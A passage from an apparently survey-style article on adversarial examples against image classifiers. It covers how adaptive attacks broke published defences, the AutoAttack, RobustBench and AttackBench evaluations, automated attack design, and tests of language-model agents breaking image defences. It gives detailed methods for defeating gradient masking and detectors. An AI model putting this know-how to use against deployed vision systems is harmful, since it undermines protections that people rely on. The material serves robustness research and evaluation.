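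Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, needed a different substitute. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. On the backward pass, the attack replaces entry k with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

which rises steadily once x passes k/10. The paper states that rounding this number down gives back the original code, but for pixel values between 0 and 1 only rounding up does.

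The thermometer encoding paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept without any encoding. The encoding had made the training worse, because the network was trained only against a weak attack. The paper's own results contained a sign that its white-box attack was weak, since that attack left 80% accuracy while adversarial images computed on another network left 67%.

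Against randomised defences, the attackers used expectation over transformation, the averaging method that Athalye and others had developed for printed objects. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over newly drawn patterns reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Against a defence that switched off neurons at random, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

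Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The partial break was of Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar picture drawn by a generator, and the attack succeeded on 45% of images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) credits them with circumventing all seven, which slightly overstates the result. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not intended as a defence. The two defences without masked gradints both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% at half the perturbation budget.

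### Thirteen defences and no common attack

Researchers took the criticism seriously. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke all of them. The sample was not random, because they picked defences that illustrated different ideas, but they reported on every defence they picked. All but one of the design teams accepted the results, and the remaining team did not reply.

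One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately disrupts the gradient. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to 0. If k is 2, the outputs (5, 3, 2.9, 1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). Raising the third output from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the result to (5, 0, 3.1, 0), so a change of 0.2 in one output changes two values in the result by about 3 each. In a network with many such layers, the loss jumps constantly as the image changes, and the gradient describes the loss only in a tiny region around the current image.

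Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and took about two million evaluations per image.

Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and measuring how the logits change. PGD's images stand out because the model is unusually confident in its wrong answer. Carlini–Wagner images stand out because they lie so close to the boundary that noise often changes their label. Averaging over the noise did not solve the first problem, so Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They chose an ordinary photograph x_t from another class and solved

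minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖₂² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

where f gives the logits. The altered image then gets nearly the same scores as an ordinary photograph. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector, which was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks, caught 17%. When the attack also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

Much of a third defence's apparent strength came from the step log(exp(y)). Mathematically, this step returns y unchanged, but on a computer it makes the gradient unstable. Attacks broke the defence once the step was removed.

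Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked against all 13. Their own classification supports this. It contains six themes:

- Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing.
- Concentrate on the parts that matter most.
- Choose an objective that makes the attack simpler.
- Make sure that a higher loss really means a better attack.
- Try other optimisers, including ones that don't use gradients.
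- Use a strong attack during adversarial training.

Even the most common theme, attacking the whole defence, applied to only seven of the 13. They also say that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a stronger claim than their case studies can establish. The case studies show that one fixed attack is not enough, but a program might still be able to choose between several.

### AutoAttack

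Croce and Hein published AutoAttack a month later. They intended it as a minimum test for new defences, one that requires no tuning and leaves the designer no settings to get wrong. It runs four attacks:

| Component | What it seeks | Information used | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Greatest error within the budget | Gradients | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss | Greatest error within the budget | Gradients | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
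| Targeted FAB | Smallest perturbation | Gradients | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Greatest error within the budget | Scores only | 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Limiting the number of classes keeps FAB's computation manageable on ImageNet. Targeting also made the attacks stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD with DLR beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models.

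An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools the first and second of four images and another fools the second and third, each leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 25%. Combining attacks also protects the test when one of them breaks down, as these results from Croce and Hein show. Each figure is the accuracy left after the attack:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
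|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

The cross-entropy version almost completely failed on the first defence, where the DLR version fooled the network on every image. FAB had no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, leaving accuracy at the network's ordinary 79.3%. Square Attack was the strongest component there because it doesn't need gradients, and it also did best on all nine MNIST models. The DLR version was the most reliable, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best component, while the largest gaps for the other three ranged from 59 to 89 points.

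AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper on 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

To test randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. They left out the FAB attack because its images end so close to the decision boundary that slight randomness can restore the correct label. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than reported, in most by more than 10 points.

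### RobustBench and its exclusions

AutoAttack became a standard largely through a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which runs it on each submitted model under the same budgets. For ℓ∞, these are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard shows that result too. By 2021 it contained more than 120 evaluations, and researchers could download over 80 of the models to test their own attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, but objects that it has no undefended models for comparison, so readers can't see how much a defence lowers ordinary accuracy.

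The leaderboard accepts a model only if its gradient with respect to the image is generally non-zero, it always gives the same answer to the same image, and it computes that answer without an optimisation loop. These conditions exclude most of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test measures their robustness reliably. Anyone who proposes a randomised defence, or one that cleans the image by repeated optimisation, therefore still needs an adaptive attack to test it.

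Some models that meet the conditions also need an adaptive attack. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 further points after the three gradient attacks had finished, which was one of the warning signs from 2018. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, the accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 0.16%, apparently on a different network with the same defence. AutoAttack showed that the published accuracy of 52.4% was far too high, but it still overestimated the defence's robustness.

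AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The rule is based on this one case, and in 2021 no other model on the leaderboard triggered it. The warning also can't detect a weakness that all four attacks miss.

By contrast, new attacks on well-studied defences find little that earlier attacks missed. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best attack on the leaderboard was only 0.03 points stronger than the second best, which was 0.04 points stronger than the third. Many papers tested new attacks mainly on this network and one other, where even a much better algorithm could hardly stand out. Repeated testing on the same two networks may also have favoured attacks that suit them.

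The standard test has not ended the cycle of defences and adaptive attacks, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes as persistent. The paper also finds serious limits in the defences that survive. Adversarial training becomes harder with larger models, lowers ordinary accuracy, and protects mainly against the type of perturbation used in training. Certified defences based on random noise require a lot of computation, and their proofs typically cover only perturbations so small that larger ones can still go unnoticed.

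### Finding faults in the attack

Looking only at the final accuracy, a researcher can't tell why an attack failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, treat the failed attack as a program to debug. They describe six faults, each with a sign that software can detect:

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no usable gradient | The gradient is 0 or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
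| The gradient is too noisy | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| The code discards a success | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one doesn't | Return the best image found |
| The attack stops too soon | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 iterations | Take more steps or larger ones |
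| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include the missing part |
| The attack is stuck in a flat region | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third fault is in the attack's code, not the defence. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.9 before the attack and by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 after the first, second and third steps. The second step fools the model, but the third moves the image back across the boundary. If the program returns only the last image, the test counts the model as robust on this image. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most popular Python libraries for adversarial attacks. Adding a few lines of code to save the best image corrects it.

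AutoAttack had a related fault. When it found no adversarial example, it returned the original photograph. This is harmless in an ordinary test, but in a transfer attack, an image that narrowly fails on the surrogate might still fool the target, and AutoAttack discarded such images.

The first four remedies are fairly mechanical. The last two still need someone who understands the defence, which fits the experience of Tramèr and colleagues. The indicators detect only known faults, so a clean result doesn't prove that the attack was strong enough.

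### AttackBench: ranking the attacks

Unlike RobustBench, which ranks defences, AttackBench ranks attacks. New attacks usually beat their predecessors in the papers that introduce them, but each paper chooses its own models, settings and amount of computation. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran all the attacks under the same conditions. The 2025 version of their study counts 20 gradient-based attacks, though it lists 22 names because it includes some variants. Most have several implementations, written by their inventors or by the makers of six software libraries, for a total of 102.

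They tested all 102 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, using the full 10,000 test images, and 35 selected attacks on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. All the attacks were untargeted and kept their default settings, apart from small adjustments to fit the limit on computation.

AttackBench limits each attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A counter around the model tracks these passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the counter returns the correct label and a gradient of 0, so the program can finish without making further progress. The counter also saves the closest adversarial example found at any point, which removes the fault that Pintor and colleagues had found in the libraries.

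AttackBench compares attacks by the smallest perturbation they find, so it has to run a fixed-budget attack several times with different perturbation budgets. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a range containing the smallest successful budget, then narrows that range. It tries ten budgets in total, so each run gets about 200 forward and backward passes, or 100 gradient steps.

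### How the score works

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. Together, these distances form the results of an imaginary best attack, a*. The optimality of a real attack a on one model is

(ρε₀ − A(a)) / (ρε₀ − A(a*))

Here ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a* leaves no image correctly classified. A is the area under the robust accuracy curve between budgets of 0 and ε₀. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0% means it never succeeded within ε₀. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over all models for a dataset.

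Suppose there are two attacks and four images, one of which the model gets wrong without any attack:

| Image | Distance found by attack 1 | Distance found by attack 2 | Best distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | No success | 8 |
| 4, already misclassified | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary accuracy ρ is 0.75 and ε₀ is 8, so ρε₀ is 6. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with anything above 8 counted as 8. This area is (2 + 4 + 8 + 0)/4 = 3.5 for the best attack, 4.25 for attack 1, and 3.75 for attack 2. Attack 1 scores (6 − 4.25)/(6 − 3.5) = 70%, and attack 2 scores (6 − 3.75)/(6 − 3.5) = 90%.

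Attack 2 scores best even though it never fools the model on image 3. The hardest image sets ε₀, so even the best attack gains nothing in its score from that image. Readers therefore need the success rate as well as the optimality score. On ImageNet, for example, VFGA, a fast few-pixel attack, had an optimality of 71.2% although it failed on more than a third of the images.

The score also depends on which attacks are compared. One of the five CIFAR-10 models uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues needed about two million evaluations per image to attack. Gradient attacks limited to 2,000 passes probably miss perturbations much smaller than the ones they find on that model. A high score on it only means that an attack did about as well as the others combined.

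### The leaders

The years are those in which the methods first appeared.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | Optimality | ImageNet leader | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (2024) | 98.4% | σ-zero (2024) | 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (2021) | 93.2% | Auto-PGD (2020) | 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN (2018) and Auto-PGD (2020) | 92.9% | DDN (2018) | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD (2020) | 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD (2020) | 99.2% |

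Only the ℓ0 leader is clearly ahead. FMN, second under ℓ0, scored 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet. Old methods do surprisingly well under the other norms. The basic iterative method of 2016 reached 98.0% on ImageNet under ℓ∞, about one point behind the leader. But σ-zero is the only attack in the comparison newer than 2021, so the results don't show that nobody has improved on the attacks of 2020.

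Attacks with similar ranks can differ greatly in running time. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD led PDPGD by 0.7 points under ℓ1 but took about three times as long. Cinà and Rony, the benchmark's joint first authors, also led the development of σ-zero and DDN. Their code is public, so others can check the results, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### When the code matters more than the method

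Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in performance than two different attacks. Cinà and colleagues report that the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. They found that ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, and the extra runs use up the 2,000 allowed passes before the attack has tried smaller perturbation budgets.

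This comparison exaggerates the effect of the code because it also involves two different algorithms. The 90.9% came from ℓ1-APGD, the version of Auto-PGD designed for that norm, and the 26% came from ordinary Auto-PGD. On one of the CIFAR-10 models, the best result was 88% for ℓ1-APGD and 72% for ordinary Auto-PGD. The difference in algorithms therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

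An attack's original code doesn't always outperform later versions. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% for optimality under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in AdvLib, Rony's library, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions have different default losses, cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice between these losses changed average robust accuracy by only about 5.5 points, although robust accuracy isn't directly comparable with optimality.

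Some programs did not work properly. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed during the projection step, and Torchattacks' DeepFool code failed on certain labels. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which had come closest to σ-zero in the σ-zero paper, was among the five worst implementations under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its Foolbox version fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38% to 43% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. By the rules of 2018, such a rate indicates a fault in how the attack ran, so the ranking is weak evidence about the method itself.

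### What the best attacks have in common

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so the step length, as in DDN, doesn't depend on the gradient's size. The first-placed attacks all take large steps at first and smaller ones later, either on a schedule or when progress stops. Few of the leading attacks use momentum or optimisers such as Adam.

Cinà and colleagues did not add or remove these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the ranking how much each contributes. A changing step size may matter less than it seems, since the basic iterative method uses a fixed step size in each run and still came close to the leading attacks under ℓ∞.

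No attack reached 100% on either dataset, so even the top-ranked attacks missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. This supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several methods. But AttackBench can't identify the best combination because it excludes attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, which was decisive on MNIST and k-Winners-Take-All.

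## 2020–2026: programs that design attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence. A program can instead search for attacks that suit a particular defence, because most attacks consist of interchangeable parts. PGD, for example, combines a starting point, a loss, a step rule, a projection and a number of steps. Five options for each part would give 3,125 attacks.

A program can also score each attack without human help. It checks that the altered images stay within the budget, runs them through the model and counts the wrong answers. Unrestricted attacks are an exception, because people still have to check the images.

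### Sequences of existing attacks

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searched for the best sequence of existing attacks. Each attack in the sequence starts from the image the previous one produced, whereas the attacks in AutoAttack work independently. Between attacks, the program clips or rescales the total change to keep it within the budget.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the program could choose from six attacks or leave a place in the sequence empty. It also chose one of eight budgets and one of eight numbers of iterations for each attack. A sequence of three therefore has (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible settings. The program minimises

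−(number of images fooled) + α · (total number of iterations)

Suppose α is 0.1. A sequence that fools the model on 520 images in 200 iterations scores −500, while one that fools it on 525 images in 400 iterations scores −485. Lower scores are better, so the program selects the shorter sequence.

The search used a genetic algorithm and took three GPU-days on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The best sequence ran an attack with several target classes for 50 iterations, ran it again for 25, and finished with 125 iterations on a Carlini–Wagner loss.

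On seven CIFAR-10 defences, this sequence left accuracy only 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did, but it used 800 gradient computations per image instead of 4,850. On two ImageNet defences, accuracy was about two points lower than with AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues say they tested 1,000 ImageNet images, but a single run on 1,000 images can't give a figure such as 19.41%, so it is unclear what they measured.

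The choice of search method mattered. The genetic algorithm reduced accuracy to 49.2%, while the best of 100 random sequences reduced it only to 52.1%. Random search therefore did worse than the strongest single attack, which reduced accuracy to 50.1% on its own. However, random search had much less time than the genetic algorithm, about eight hours.

The same program can design transfer attacks if it scores each sequence on a second model. In this setting it tended to select simple components such as the fast gradient sign method, which fits the earlier evidence that stronger attacks overfit the surrogate. The sequences were only slightly better than a plain ensemble of attacks on five of six pairs of models, lowering accuracy by at most 0.6 points more, and were slightly worse on the sixth.

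The strongest result came from unrestricted attacks on two models that distinguish birds from bicycles. Both had resisted nearly every attack in the pool when it was used alone, but adding artificial fog twice and then running a gradient-free attack reduced their accuracy to around zero. Two layers of fog at full strength might also hide the bird from a person, in which case some of these answers would not be errors.

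### Searching for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues had written in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. Their program searches over three kinds of choice:

- The attack and its settings. The program has eight attacks, including PGD, FAB, NES and Square Attack, and can add random starts or average the gradient over random changes.
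- The loss. It can be targeted or untargeted, use logits or probabilities, and have one of several formulas.
- Changes to the network. The program can delete any layer whose input and output have the same size, or replace a layer on the backward pass, as in BPDA. It computes the attack on the modified network but tests the images on the real one.

The score is the share of images that the attack fools, with the cross-entropy loss as a tie-breaker. Testing every candidate on every image would take too long, so the search works in stages:

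1. Try the network changes one at a time with Auto-PGD, and keep the best version.
2. Test 64 attacks on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next settings.
3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, then keep the best four and test them on 400. The best of these four wins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the images that the winner failed to fool, until there are three attacks.

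One round of steps 2 and 3 attacks at most 11,200 images in total. Running all 64 candidates on 10,000 images would take 640,000.

Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defences, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack where a defence required it. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack, using a measure that also covers defences with detectors. Some searches received extra running time or more than three attacks.

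| Defence, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Search, usual settings | Search, extra resources | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained model | 62.80% | 62.79% | – | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All, ε = 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All, ε = 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | – | 0.16% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
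| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | – | 0% |

Yao and colleagues report gains of 3.0 to 50.8 points on ten defences. The two largest gains needed the extra resources. On the first k-Winners-Take-All network, the attack took 38 hours, compared with 2.6 for AutoAttack, and with the usual time limit the gain was only 1.35 points. On five leading adversarially trained models, the search changed the result by less than 0.1 points. These models have no special mechanism to get around, and every attack found for them was a version of Auto-PGD.

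Yao and colleagues also say that their attacks were often faster than AutoAttack, but they don't count the time spent searching for those attacks. On the leading adversarially trained model in the table, the attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but the search took another 761, for a total of 987. Including the search time makes AutoAttack faster on every defence where the attack alone was faster.

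The program's changes to the network could replace some expert work. In one test, a defence added image compression and a distorted output function to an existing model, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 15.3%. The program removed the output function and reduced accuracy to 5.2%, about the same as for the model without these additions. Attackers had designed a substitute for thermometer encoding by hand in 2018, and the program trained a small network to serve as the substitute. The same attack then reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 18.5% when it used the identity function.

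People had also attacked three of the tested defences using methods outside the program's search space. The program beat the human attack on one, the detector by Stutz and colleagues, but needed a sequence of eight attacks to do it. It came close on the other two. The comparison probably favours the program, because Yao and colleagues built the search space from techniques that had worked in earlier adaptive attacks, and those techniques had already broken some of the 24 defences. A defence that can only be broken with a new technique would be a harder test.

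### AutoDA: attacks built from ten operations

*Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced AutoDA, which builds attacks from basic mathematical operations. These attacks use only the model's predicted label. They follow the framework of Boundary Attack, which keeps a new image only if it still fools the model and is closer to the original. AutoDA searches only for the function that proposes the new image.

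This function receives the original image x₀, the best adversarial image so far x, and random noise n. It can use ten operations: the four basic operations on numbers, addition and subtraction of vectors, multiplication and division of a vector by a number, the dot product, and ℓ2 length. An invented example shows how short such a program can be:

v = x − x₀

m = v + 0.1n

x′ = x₀ + 0.95 · ‖v‖₂ · m / ‖m‖₂

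The program randomly changes the direction from the original image and shortens the distance by 5%. In the HopSkipJump example, the four-pixel model classifies the image (0.45, 0.875, 0.125, 0.2) as "dog", and this image is 0.63 from the original "cat". Starting there, with the noise (−1, 0, −1, 1), the program proposes about (0.38, 0.83, 0.09, 0.33). The model still classifies this image as "dog", so the attack keeps it, at a distance of 0.60. With the opposite noise, the model classifies the proposed image as "cat", so the attack rejects it. AutoDA's framework also adjusts the step size during the attack, lowering it when too few proposals succeed.

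Most random programs are useless, so AutoDA discards many before it tests them on a model. A program must use all three inputs and bring the image closer to the original in ten trial runs. For example, x + n would usually fail because adding noise moves the image farther from the original. AutoDA tests the remaining programs on small two-class networks that process more than 60,000 images per second. Each program's score is the final distance from the original divided by the initial distance, so reducing the distance from 0.84 to 0.50 gives a score of about 0.60.

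Fu and colleagues report that the best programs matched or beat leading decision-based attacks on larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, including defended ones. The programs also shared a sequence of operations with existing attacks, which Fu and colleagues take as support for the human designs. This support is weaker than it seems because AutoDA gives every program three lines that are common in those designs. The lines compute the difference between the two images and the length and direction of that difference. A program can leave their results unused, but AutoDA makes that less likely.

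### Language models as designers

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept this framework but had a language model write the proposal function. The language model writes a set of functions from a short description. A test program runs each one and measures the average ℓ2 distance of the resulting images. The language model then combines two of the functions into a new one, or changes one slightly. The best functions go on to the next round.

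On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues report that the generated attacks succeed more often and use less computation than existing methods. They estimate that designing an attack this way takes one to two days, compared with one to two months with AutoDA or by hand. Their claim that the first functions did not depend on human design principles is too strong, because people designed the framework and the prompt suggests the same kinds of operation that AutoDA uses. The language model may also have learned about Boundary Attack from its training data.

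*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents given more than 30 published attacks on text models produced stronger ones, mostly by recombining them. This result may not carry over to images, because text is made of separate symbols, while pixel values can change in small steps that a gradient can guide.

### Agents against published image defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break image defences from research papers. An agent here is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next.

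To find the defences, Carlini and colleagues began with almost all of the 612,495 preprints posted to one server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defence papers. The researchers then selected 211 by hand, looking for varied defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these, which gave 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published methods in short, clear code.

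The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its ordinary accuracy, so a defence with 90% ordinary accuracy counts as broken below 45%. Even a perfect agent might score below 100%, because an effective defence can make this threshold impossible to reach. For example, the best attacks known in 2021 left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with just over half of its ordinary accuracy.

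The latest scores come from the conference version of the study, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published under the same title:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Exercise scores are therefore a poor predictor of performance on real research code. All these scores date from 2025, and newer models can probably do better.

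In the first version of the study, general-purpose coding agents broke no defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that worked in four stages. The table shows the number of research defences, out of 51, for which this agent completed each stage with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on research code at the time.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
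| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many gradient steps | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it could compute a gradient, mostly because it could not convert their complicated image processing into a suitable form. Its failures at later stages were more like the problems that human attackers face. In one case, it invented a gradient for a step that had no derivative, but the gradient was useless for the attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never correctly identified a remedy. Giving it a published attack on the defence did not help much.

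Old software explains part of the gap between exercises and research code. Sixteen of the research defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Excluding these 16 defences, Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of 35, or 31%, still well below its 54% on the exercises.

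## How fast the literature grows, and why

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019) put the literature at over 1,000 papers in August 2019, growing by more than one a day. Carlini also kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group at the university now continues the list. Every week the group collects new papers from the preprint server arXiv and uses a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to pick out the relevant ones. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, or about eight a day.

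| Period | New papers | Papers per day |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 to mid-September 2025 | At most 12,700 | At most 5.7 |
| Mid-September 2025 to February 2026 | 1,235 | 7.4 |
| March 2026 | 248 | 8.0 |
| April 2026 | 241 | 8.0 |
| May 2026 | 341 | 11.0 |
| June 2026 | 295 | 9.8 |
| July 2026 | 220 | 7.1 |
| August 2026 | 226 | 7.3 |

Papers appeared no faster in July and August 2026 than in the previous winter, and both months were below the year's monthly average of about 244 papers. The peak in May and June may be related to the conference calendar, since NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May and many authors post a preprint at about the same time. One year of data isn't enough to separate a trend from such seasonal effects.

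Over the longer period, growth seems to have slowed. If the rate had risen steadily from two papers a day in August 2019 and averaged 5.7, it would have passed nine a day by September 2025, or ten if it had started at one a day. The actual rate over the following months was 7.4. Either most of the acceleration came in the early years, or Waseda's classifier excludes papers that Carlini would have counted.

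### What the list counts

The classifier scores each paper by its words, giving most weight to those that are frequent in that paper but rare in others, and accepts every paper that scores at least 40%. On papers held back from training, its AUC was 0.998, which means a paper from Carlini's list outscored one from outside it in 99.8% of random pairs.

Even a classifier this good can let in many unrelated papers, because they greatly outnumber the relevant ones. If 20,000 unrelated papers appeared in a month and 0.5% of them passed the cut-off, the list would gain 100 wrong entries. The August 2026 entries include a paper on a mathematical game about dividing up resources and one on Spectre, a security flaw in computer processors.

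The total also depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Minimum score | Papers in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 226 |
| 50% | 171 |
| 70% | 104 |
| 90% | 40 |

A stricter cut-off would also exclude some relevant papers. *UniTexture*, the attack that repaints a plate or bowl to mislead a robot, scored 71%, and *SegPAR*, the few-pixel attack on segmentation, scored 56%. Eight papers a day is therefore a rough figure. Comparisons between months are more reliable because the same cut-off applies to every month.

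Most of the papers have little to do with attacks on images. Judging by their titles, roughly 90 of the 226 August papers concern language models, other text classifiers or software agents built on language models. Common subjects are jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Many other papers are about defences, tampering with training data, or malware and network traffic.

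About 20 of the August titles clearly describe a new attack that uses altered images, patches or textures, and about a dozen more might. That is about two new image attacks every three days, or one a day if all the uncertain titles are included. The higher rate is close to the one Carlini gave for the whole subject in 2019. Counting by title misses attacks in papers whose titles mention only robustness.

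### Machine learning grew too

Any explanation specific to adversarial examples has to account for growth beyond that of machine learning as a whole. NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019 and 21,575 in 2025, 3.2 times as many. If research on adversarial examples had grown at the same rate, one paper a day in 2019 would have become about three by 2025.

Language models account for much of the remaining increase. Without the roughly 90 papers on text and language models, the August list would have about 136 papers, or 4.4 a day. This comparison slightly understates the growth, because the 2019 figure included some attacks on text. Conference submissions are also an imperfect baseline, because authors often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Even so, the general growth of machine learning probably explains most of the increase outside language models. Without a similar count of titles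 from 2019, it is unclear whether image attacks grew faster or slower than the rest.

General growth explains why there are more researchers and papers, but not why so many researchers can still find a new attack to publish.

### New models to attack

The titles most clearly support the explanation that new kinds of model lead to new attacks. Of the roughly 20 new image attacks in August 2026, 16 name a particular task or type of model in their titles. Three target vision-language-action models, which control robots. Others target text recognition, chest X-rays, thermal cameras, face recognition and a network that reconstructs a 3D scene from several photographs. The remaining four are general transfer attacks. None of the 20 titles describes a better white-box attack on an ordinary image classifier, which was the field's early focus.

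Adapting an attack to a new model can take substantial work. The designer has to decide what counts as an error, which part of the output to disturb and how long the disturbance must last. Tae and Lee, for example, attacked the robot model π0 with PGD, an old algorithm, but first had to work out which step of the model's computation to target.

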